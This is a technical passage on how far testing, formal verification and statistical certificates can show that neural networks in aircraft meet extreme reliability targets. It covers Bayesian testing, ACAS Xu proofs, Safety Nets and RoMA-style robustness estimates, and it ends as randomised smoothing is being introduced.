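The number of test hours needed to support a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is hard to dispute. Critics can only add evidence from outside the test, make the tests faster or more informative, or collect the hours from aircraft already in service.

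### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. "Confidence" then means the assessor's degree of belief, after the update, that the failure rate is below the limit. People compare it with the confidence level of the zero-failure rule, although the two have different meanings.

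Few assessors could justify a complete prior, which has to give a probability to every range of rates. When a test produces no failures, the result also depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have chosen for mathematical convenience. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p in the claim. Out of all the priors that agree with this statement, the method uses the one that supports the claim least. That prior places the belief θ exactly at ε and the remaining doubt just above p. After n tests without a failure,

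confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The zero-failure rule, which a well-known RAND Corporation study used, requires 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim at 95% confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

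The same formula applies to the runway detector. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that it misses no more than one runway in 100,000, about 8,300 approaches without a miss raise confidence in the 10⁻⁴ limit to 95%, compared with 29,956 under the zero-failure rule. If the assessor is only 10% sure, about 57,000 are needed. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and 90% prior belief in 10⁻¹⁰, the requirement is still 830 million hours, or about 95,000 years, compared with 340,000 years under the zero-failure rule.

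The reduction in testing comes entirely from θ, and the method does not supply evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simulation and from verifying simple backup safety systems that contain no machine learning. In that case, much of the 90% confidence would be in the backup rather than the network. This form of prior knowledge also cannot support any limit below the goal, ε, however many miles the cars cover.

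A more ambitious prior gives some probability to the software having no faults. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines this probability with the failure probability the software would have if it did contain faults. The approach suits small, simple programs. Salako and Zhao apply it to a nuclear reactor's protection system in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), but they say that nobody can expect a self-driving car's software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same must be true of a runway detector whose developers know that it misses some runways.

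Failures greatly weaken a conservative argument. After one fatality, Zhao and colleagues' argument requires 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, more than three times what would be required with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the type of failure also matters. They consider a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the assessor cannot exclude the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms, a single false alarm rules that possibility out. If the assessor's confidence rested on it, that confidence drops to zero and no further testing can restore it.

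Confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before its first error and then needs about 10¹³ more to regain the assessor's 95% confidence. An assessor whose records do not distinguish the two kinds of error would require about a thousandth as many decisions to regain that confidence. So a method its users call conservative can give an optimistic answer when the records lack detail. For a runway detector, the log would have to separate missed runways from runways reported in the wrong place.

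### Faster tests and simulated rare events

Butler and Finelli describe a case in which testing works at extreme targets. The required time depends on how often the system has to act in service and how long each test takes. Suppose a test takes a tenth of a second and the requirement is again 10⁻⁹ for ten hours. Testing then takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that acts once an hour, 16 months for one that acts once a day, and 16 days for one that acts once a month. A flight control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so it cannot benefit from these shorter test times. An emergency function that rarely has to act might, if each test is that quick. Butler and Finelli warn that systems that act less often usually take longer per input, and that checking the answers can take longer than producing them.

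Engineers can run thousands of copies of a network in parallel if its weights are fixed and it judges each picture separately, so computing time is less of an obstacle. But they lack billions of different, realistic pictures with known answers. Simulators can produce that many pictures. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

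Engineers can also make each simulated test more informative by concentrating on dangerous situations, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose that low sun on a wet runway occurs on one approach in 10,000, and that the detector misses the runway on a tenth of those approaches. This adds 10⁻⁵ to its failure probability. With approaches drawn in their natural proportions, engineers would need about ten million to see 100 such misses. If they simulate only low sun on wet runways, 1,000 approaches are enough, and they multiply the resulting proportion by 10⁻⁴ to allow for how rare the situation is. The general estimate is

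p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · m(xᵢ), with w(x) = f(x) / g(x).

Here m is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, f describes how often a situation x occurs in service, and g describes how often the engineers simulate it.

The estimate is accurate only if f is. If low sun on a wet runway really occurs once in 1,000 approaches, the engineers have underestimated its contribution by a factor of ten. They must also simulate every kind of situation in which the detector fails. If it fails on snow-covered runways too, and g never produces snow, the estimate omits those failures and the engineers can't tell from the results. Finally, the detector must miss the same things in simulated pictures as in real ones. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this family typically require fully specified priors, detailed data or validated simulation models.

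The last of these requirements limits what simulation can do for a target of 10⁻⁹. A simulator that omits a cause of failure with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would make the detector look a hundred times better than it is. To rule out such omissions, engineers would need to compare the simulator with tens of millions of real flights, which it was supposed to replace. Simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses, and for targets at which engineers can still check its predictions against real flights.

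### Evidence from service

Aircraft in service accumulate hours under real conditions at no extra cost to the testers. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2016), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, says such evidence needs detailed operating logs with all relevant parameters, no failures, and no masked failures. He warns against simply putting the number of hours into a formula from IEC 61508. For the flight control systems of commercial aircraft, he says, one would need data from the operating lifetime of an entire fleet.

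Masked failures are a particular problem for a runway detector that only supplements other guidance. If the detector misses the runway while the pilots can see it and the instrument landing system works, the aircraft lands normally and the miss may go unrecorded. Hours without an incident are then evidence about the whole aircraft, including its crew, and not about the network. To count the network's misses, somebody has to store the images and determine afterwards where the runway was.

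A system that intervenes is harder to judge. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the reconstruction depends on a model. Developers can avoid this by running a network in the background, where its answers do not affect the vehicle. This also lets them collect evidence before they have approval to rely on the network.

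Service evidence applies to the version that was in service. Retraining changes the weights, so the assessor has to argue that the new network is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further driving an updated car needs if the original version drove 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support their claim. If the assessor is 99% sure that the updated version is at least as safe, it needs about 19 million further miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original did, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the car meets the engineering goal.

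### When a test counts for less than one

All these calculations assume that each test provides one new and correct piece of information about the network in service. Video frames are the most obvious exception. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model in which a test fails with probability x overall but with probability λ if the previous test failed. When failures cluster, λ is much larger than x. The chance of n successes in a row is

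(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ exp(−n(1 − λ)x).

If n tests are independent and each fails with probability x, the chance of seeing no failures is about exp(−nx). If failures are correlated, so that one failure is followed by another with probability λ, the chance is about exp(−n(1 − λ)x). The n tests then provide only as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent ones. Since a run of failures lasts 1/(1 − λ) tests on average, the effective sample size for a network tested on video frames is the number of frames divided by the average length of a run.

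Suppose again that errors come in runs of 90 frames, or three seconds. Testers who treat the frames as independent would think that 17 minutes of error-free video (29,956 frames) is enough to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per frame. They actually need 90 times as much, about 25 hours.

Frames from one flight also share the runway, the weather and the camera. Xwing's test set contains 3,488 pictures from nine flights. If the network had made no mistake on any of them and the pictures were independent, the upper limit on its failure probability at 95% confidence would be about 9 × 10⁻⁴. If all pictures from a flight succeed or fail together, there are only nine tests, and the limit is 28%. A common rule of thumb for values in between is

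effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of pictures per flight and ρ is the correlation between two pictures from the same flight. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,488 pictures to the equivalent of 88, and the limit becomes about 3%. It is safer to count approaches in the first place, though approaches to the same airport on the same foggy morning are not independent either.

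Testers seldom know how strong the dependence between tests is. In their study of correlated tests, Salako and Zhao let the assessor express doubt about independence as a probability. Their assessor starts out 75% sure that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000 and wants to claim that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. As tests without a failure accumulate, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls, because a very long perfect record begins to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the checking procedure missed failures, rather than that the system is reliable. Only an assessor who believes that the system may be perfect avoids this decline, and even then confidence has a ceiling. By their formula, an assessor who is 70% sure of perfection and gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests can never be more than about 93% confident.

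The number of tests can also be misleading if the mix of conditions differs from that in service. Suppose one in a hundred test approaches takes place at night, compared with one in ten in service. A test of 29,956 approaches with no failures then includes only about 300 at night, which support a limit of about 1% on the failure probability at night. Night approaches alone could therefore contribute up to 10⁻³ to the failure probability in service, ten times the target, even though the test found no failures. Testers who deliberately include many difficult cases find more faults, but they have to weight the results by how often each case occurs in service before they can state a failure probability.

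Testing several networks on the same data and keeping the best one also weakens the result. A detector exactly at the 10⁻⁴ limit has a 5% chance of passing a test of 29,956 approaches. If 20 such detectors fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing α by the number of candidates corrects for this, and with 20 candidates it doubles the test to about 59,900 approaches.

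This correction requires little extra testing, but it works only if the developers count every candidate and build none of them with knowledge of the test pictures. If they look at the pictures on which a network failed and add similar ones to the training data, they can learn little about new approaches from the next result on the same test set. Durand and colleagues' separate certification team is meant to prevent this, and it would need a fresh test set each time a detector failed and was retrained.

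Finally, every test needs a correct answer to compare against. If people mislabel one picture in a thousand, a perfect network will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests, and no network can pass a test for 10⁻⁴. Testers can remove most of these false failures by having experts recheck every picture where the network and the label disagree. But this check misses pictures where both are wrong in the same way. For example, haze may hide a runway from both the network and the person labelling the picture. Such shared mistakes become more likely if developers use a similar network to suggest labels.

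If a share h of the real failures goes unnoticed in this way, the upper limit on the failure rate that the test supports rises by a factor of 1/(1 − h). With half of the failures hidden, 29,956 tests with no observed failures support a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴. Running more tests with the same labels does not show how large h is. To estimate it, testers have to recheck a random sample of the pictures on which network and label agree, preferably against a source other than the picture, such as the aircraft's recorded position. At a target of 10⁻⁴ that sample has to be very large, because a rate of one shared mistake per 10,000 pictures would already equal the target.

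## Proofs that cover every input in a stated domain

Tests examine a finite number of inputs, and engineers need statistics to say anything about the rest. A formal proof covers every input in a set X that someone has defined in advance, even if the set is infinite. It establishes that the network's output N(x) always lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs:

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y.

This statement contains no probability or confidence level, and it holds regardless of how often each input occurs in service. PROVEN starts from a worst-case bound of this kind.

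Programs called verifiers search X for a counterexample, an input whose output lies outside Y. A verifier disproves the property by finding a counterexample and proves it by showing that none exists, but it often runs out of time before it can do either.

### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y. Each hidden unit applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function that replaces negative values with zero:

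h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, x would have to be both 1 and −1, but the intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x.

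Splitting on the first unit solves the problem. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x in the range, which completes the proof. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the first case would have produced the counterexample x = 1.

Sloping upper bounds can make the split unnecessary. When x is between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. These lines add up to 1, so h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1. Leading verifiers calculate linear bounds like these and split only where the bounds are too loose.

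### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which no known method is always fast.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

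1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause's result is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results, so its output can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are easier to verify.

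Guy Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. A set of 45 neural networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

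Reluplex extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily lets some ReLUs have outputs that don't match their inputs, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into cases only after several repairs have failed. The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on up to 45. For example, they proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. They also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is nearby and approaching from the left.

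Other properties were false. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers considered this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Another counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Reluplex took about ten days of computing in total for the cases it settled, and it ran out of time on five others.

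### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In the 2026 edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers, three tools decided all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

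α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Its results on five groups of cases show how much difficulty varies.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
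| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove about it. The VGG-16 proofs concern changes to the pixels of individual photographs, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of the situations the system may encounter. Architecture also matters, because the transformers are tiny but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

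Even networks trained to be easy to verify fall far short of 0.9999. One such network labels 83.54% of a standard set of small colour photographs correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved for 66.04% of the photographs that the label stays correct when each pixel changes by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. It left another 6.58% undecided after up to 1,000 seconds each.

Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results, or violations reported without a valid counterexample, for eight of the 13 tools. One tool had 955, which its developer attributed largely to a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool.

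A tool with no recorded errors may still have made some, because nobody knows the right answer to many of the competition's cases. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than the competition's winner. The people who set those cases had removed most of the ones with counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would rarely have been caught. The organisers have since added some problems with known answers, built much like those in the NP-completeness proof. They eventually want every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

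### Safety Nets: a network plus a list of its mistakes

For collision avoidance, engineers can verify more than selected properties because the table specifies the right answer. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compare a network with its table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. In operation, the system checks these stored exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match. The combination therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point.

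The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested two simplified open-source systems. HCAS advises turns and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception lists | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
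| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Without the exception list, the VCAS networks would be wrong at about one grid point in 45, far more often than the one in 10,000 that a 0.9999 target allows. The list corrects every one of these errors. A less accurate network can reach the same result with a longer list, so accuracy affects only how much memory is needed. The best results came from networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units each. Larger networks took up more memory themselves without reliably shortening the list.

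Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and with the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. The first comparison favors the Safety Nets because HCAS and VCAS have far fewer states than the real system. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points in total, and VCAS has about 36 million. Storing one byte per point for the advisory would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take. A more compact format for the exceptions could reduce the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB.

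The benefit would have to come at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the complete ACAS Xu specification has about 1.2 billion states for each network. If a network still got 99.65% of them right, its list would contain about four million exceptions. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified system.

The guarantee also depends on how the system treats situations between grid points. It rounds them to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between neighbouring values. HCAS uses 41 bearings for a full circle. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5°. An earlier version of Safety Nets used verifiers to prove agreement over whole boxes between grid points. That result is stronger, but it covers only one time to closest approach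 and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

### From correct advisories to avoided collisions

Agreement with a table does not guarantee that aircraft stay apart, because separation also depends on how they move after each advisory. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) combines proofs about VCAS-type networks with a model of this motion to bound the probability of a near mid-air collision (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other).

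They divide the possible situations into small cells and use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell. The bound P(c) for a cell c assumes the worst of these advisories:

P(c) = max over a of Σ T(c′ | c, a) · P(c′)

Here a runs over the possible advisories, and T is the probability that the aircraft will be in cell c′ one second later. Collision cells have P = 1. If an outcome could lead to several cells, the method assigns its whole probability to the most dangerous one. The result can therefore be too high but not too low, if the motion model is right.

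In that model, the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or hold its vertical speed. The aircraft with the system responds one second late, and after an advisory to climb or descend it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

A bound of this kind can be true but too loose to be useful. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's descent rate fixed, the first calculation gave a collision probability of at most 1, which is true of any probability. Splitting the critical cells further, until there were 12 million of them, lowered the bound to 0.0268. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It showed that the collision probability is below 0.0605 for every situation 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, and below 0.0473 if both are flying level.

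The original table gave similar, slightly lower probabilities under the same motion model. Most of the remaining risk therefore seems to come from the encounters and the assumed responses, and a network that copied the table perfectly would still carry that risk. Sydney Katz and colleagues say their method will not scale well to inputs such as images, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

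### Whether "proved" means probability 1

If a proof shows that no input in X violates a property, the probability of a violation is zero for every mix of inputs from X, and engineers don't need to know the operational profile. For that property, the result is stronger than any target below 1, such as 0.9999. But the proof concerns a mathematical function, and a failure condition is an effect on an aircraft, so proving the property doesn't by itself show that the failure condition has probability zero.

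The proved property may be too weak to rule out unsafe advice. A network that never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is ahead could still advise a turn towards it. Comparing the network with a complete table avoids this problem, but any mistake in the table then becomes part of the specification, and a Safety Net will reproduce it exactly.

The onboard computer may also compute a different function from the one in the proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. The order of additions in a network can depend on the processor and the software, so two computers can get different outputs from the same weights and input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that an attacker can use these differences to build a network whose predictions flip in one particular computing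 environment. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic does not rule out this attack.

Such deliberate tampering is an extreme case, but rounding also matters for ordinary networks when two outputs are nearly equal. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee a correct result. For a Safety Net, engineers could use the aircraft's own computer to repeat the comparison with the table, since the number of grid points is finite.

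The remaining doubt puts a limit on the probability that an assessor can claim:

P(failure) ≤ P(input outside X) + P(some assumption is false)

The assumptions are that the property is sufficient, the verifier is correct and the deployed computer behaves like the network in the proof. An assessor who is 99.9% sure that all three hold can use the proof to support a failure probability no lower than about 10⁻³, even if no input ever leaves X. Supporting a lower probability requires either stronger evidence for the assumptions or evidence that the aircraft would usually be safe even if one of them were false.

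### Why nobody can specify a runway in pixels

The inputs of a collision avoidance network are physical quantities, so engineers can write "the other aircraft is less than 2,000 feet away" as an inequality. A runway detector, however, receives only brightness values. To prove that the detector finds every runway, a verifier would need a formula that separates pictures with a runway from pictures without one. Nobody can write that formula or the detailed requirements that DO-178C assumes.

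A Safety Net checks every grid point, but checking every possible picture is infeasible. Even a digit image with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, and a person would have to decide what each one shows.

Researchers therefore usually start from a picture that a person has labelled and prove that the network keeps that label throughout a perturbation region, the set of small changes to that picture. One group of 100 competition cases uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The best tools proved 93 of them, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

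Another approach places a second network, a generator, in front of the one under test. In one set of cases, the generator draws a picture of a vehicle from five numbers: the vehicle's distance and four values that control the surroundings. The property to prove is that the tested network's estimate of the distance is close to the distance given to the generator. This makes the specification precise and reduces thousands of pixels to five inputs, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw. It doesn't show that those pictures resemble what a real camera would record.

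For Xwing's detector, engineers could try to prove that small pixel changes to any of the 3,488 test pictures barely move the detected corners. On the next approach, the light, the position of the aircraft and usually the runway would be different, so the new pictures would almost certainly differ from all 3,488 test pictures by more than the proofs cover. Engineers still have to sample such pictures to estimate how often the detector fails on them.

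## Statistical certificates and what each one bounds

Proofs cover only a tiny share of the pictures a camera can take, and plain testing takes tens of thousands of approaches to support even a 10⁻⁴ limit. Researchers have developed several kinds of certificate that use a limited sample to bound a probability. Some certificates sample altered copies of a single picture, and these can show that the network's answer is stable. To learn how often a detector misses a runway, engineers need a certificate based on new pictures taken in service conditions.

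### Fitting a curve to the runner-up scores

RoMA estimates how likely random disturbances, such as scratches on a lens, are to make a network misclassify a picture. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe a procedure for one picture at a time:

1. Make about 1,000 copies of the picture and change every pixel of each copy at random by no more than ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the runner-up score, the highest score for any label other than the original one.
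3. Test whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make them look more normal, and test again. If they fail again, stop without a result.
4. Calculate how far the failure threshold lies above the average score, and read off the area of the curve beyond it.

With m for the average of the scores, s for their standard deviation and δ for the threshold, all after any transformation, the result is

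z = (δ − m) / s, P(failure) ≈ 1 − Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. Levy and Katz set the threshold at a score of 0.6. They do not count a wrong label with a lower score as a failure, because they expect the system to warn its operator in such cases.

In one of their examples, the threshold lies 3.71 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to a failure probability of 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, or a probability of almost exactly 0.9999 that no failure occurs. At that rate, a set of 1,000 copies would contain no failures nine times out of ten, so the figure comes from the shape of the curve and not from observed failures.

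Small errors in the curve matter more the further out the threshold lies. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁴ (3.7 standard deviations) should have been 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. A calculated 10⁻⁹ (6.0 standard deviations) should have been 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, 25 times as high. Chance variation between samples is a smaller problem. If the scores are normal without a transformation, an estimate of 10⁻⁴ from 1,000 copies supports an upper limit of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, although RoMA reports only the estimate.

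Levy and Katz write that the normality test guarantees the soundness of the scores. But passing the test only means that the sample does not clearly deviate from a normal curve, and a sample of 1,000 rarely has more than a few scores beyond three standard deviations. If one altered copy in 1,000 falls into a small region where the network abruptly switches to another label, a sample of 1,000 copies misses this region 37% of the time. RoMA may then report a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or less when the true probability is at least 10⁻³.

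Levy and Katz tested RoMA on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Fewer than 13% of the pictures had normally distributed scores without a transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. Average robustness ranged from 97.1% for cats to 99.4% for trucks, so even trucks had a failure probability about 60 times the 10⁻⁴ target.

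They use a curve because they consider it infeasible to count such rare failures directly. That is true at 10⁻⁹, but an engineer who wants 0.9999, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, can count failures without the curve. Their comparison of categories took 37 minutes for ten million altered pictures, or about 4,500 a second. At that speed, the 29,956 copies needed to support a limit of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence would take less than seven seconds per picture. The three billion copies needed for 10⁻⁹ would take almost eight days.

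### How RoMA compares with exact counts

For very small networks, the Exact Count algorithm can calculate the right answer. It divides the input space into regions, proves for each region whether the network behaves correctly there, and adds up the volumes. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count on six artificial networks for which Exact Count finished.

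| Network | Exact robustness | RoMA's estimate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2_20 | 79.12% | 79.24% | +0.12 |
| 2_56 | 44.56% | 45.56% | +1.00 |
| 2_68 | 31.80% | 32.06% | +0.26 |
| 5_09 | 89.40% | 90.36% | +0.96 |
| 5_50 | 49.67% | 49.52% | −0.15 |
| 5_95 | 4.65% | 4.59% | −0.06 |

Levy and Perl cite this agreement to within 1% as confirmation that statistical verification is accurate enough for mission-critical uses. But one percentage point is a hundred times the 10⁻⁴ failure rate that a 0.9999 target allows, and RoMA was too optimistic for four of the six networks. The comparison also tests the curve only at thresholds within about 1.25 standard deviations of the average, because even the most robust network fails on 10.6% of inputs. Agreement there does not show that the curve is accurate at 3.7 standard deviations, let alone at 6.0.

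Levy and Perl give the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks as an example of what Exact Count can handle. In the comparison, Exact Count timed out after 24 hours on all five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA scored them between 97.2% and 99.2% in under 16 minutes each, but there are no exact values to check these scores against.

Networks with few inputs allow a calculation that needs no fitted curve. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that the input follows a normal distribution with a known average and spread. They divide the input space into boxes and use CROWN, the method on which the verifier α,β-CROWN builds, to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability of a safe output then lies between two sums:

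Σ P(safe boxes) ≤ P(safe) ≤ 1 − Σ P(unsafe boxes).

If the safe boxes hold 99.97% of the probability, the unsafe ones 0.01% and the undecided ones 0.02%, the true probability of safety lies between 0.9997 and 0.9999. The program keeps dividing the most probable undecided box until the undecided share is as small as the user wants. It runs the network on random inputs to decide where to divide, but the final bounds do not depend on chance, so they need no confidence level.

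Li and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, and report that it was up to ten times faster than basic splitting. They suggest starting from a region that holds, for example, 99.999% of the input distribution. The lower bound cannot exceed this share, so such a region could support a claim of 0.9999 but not a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. The result also holds only for the assumed noise, and images have far too many inputs to divide into boxes this way.

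### From one picture to a whole category

A regulator would want to know about more than one picture, so *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) runs RoMA on a sample of pictures from one category and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average is likely to be from the category's true average. In a test on a network with about 800,000 weights, using 100 pictures per category, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The researchers expected a high score for aeroplanes because all of those pictures showed the same type, the Airbus A320-200.

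They allowed an error of five percentage points. For aeroplanes, the certificate therefore supports a failure probability of no more than about 5.1%, roughly 500 times the 10⁻⁴ target. They put the chance of a larger error below 0.0005%, but this depends on another assumption. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the scores can never exceed, and the researchers used five standard deviations on either side of the average, estimated from the scores themselves. Robustness scores can lie anywhere between zero and one. With those limits, the inequality gives

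exp(−2 × 100 × 0.05²) = 0.61,

so it can't rule out a 61% chance that the average is more than five points too high.

gRoMA also skips every picture that the network misclassifies before anyone alters it. The network in the experiment was right on 93.7% of its test pictures, and the other 6.3% do not lower its robustness score.

DEM, the monitor by Katz and colleagues, again assesses single pictures, but it does so during operation and without a curve. It makes 1,000 altered copies of each new picture and counts how many get the same label as the original. If the count exceeds a threshold, DEM accepts the label. Otherwise, it flags the picture. Engineers set a separate threshold for each label beforehand, using ordinary pictures and adversarial ones, in which an attack program has changed the pixels by up to 0.5% so that the network gives a wrong label.

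In tests on two networks, DEM flagged between 86% and 99% of the adversarial pictures in each category. It also flagged many ordinary pictures that the network had labelled correctly, including about half of the cats. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their overall results do not meet aerospace certification standards. The tests were too small to support 0.9999. The largest group had 547 adversarial pictures, and even if DEM had caught all of them, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence would have been about 0.5%. The researchers also removed the pictures that the networks got wrong without an attack, so the tests do not show how well DEM catches ordinary mistakes.

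### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from an existing network f. For a picture x, g gives the label that f gives most often to copies of x with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel.

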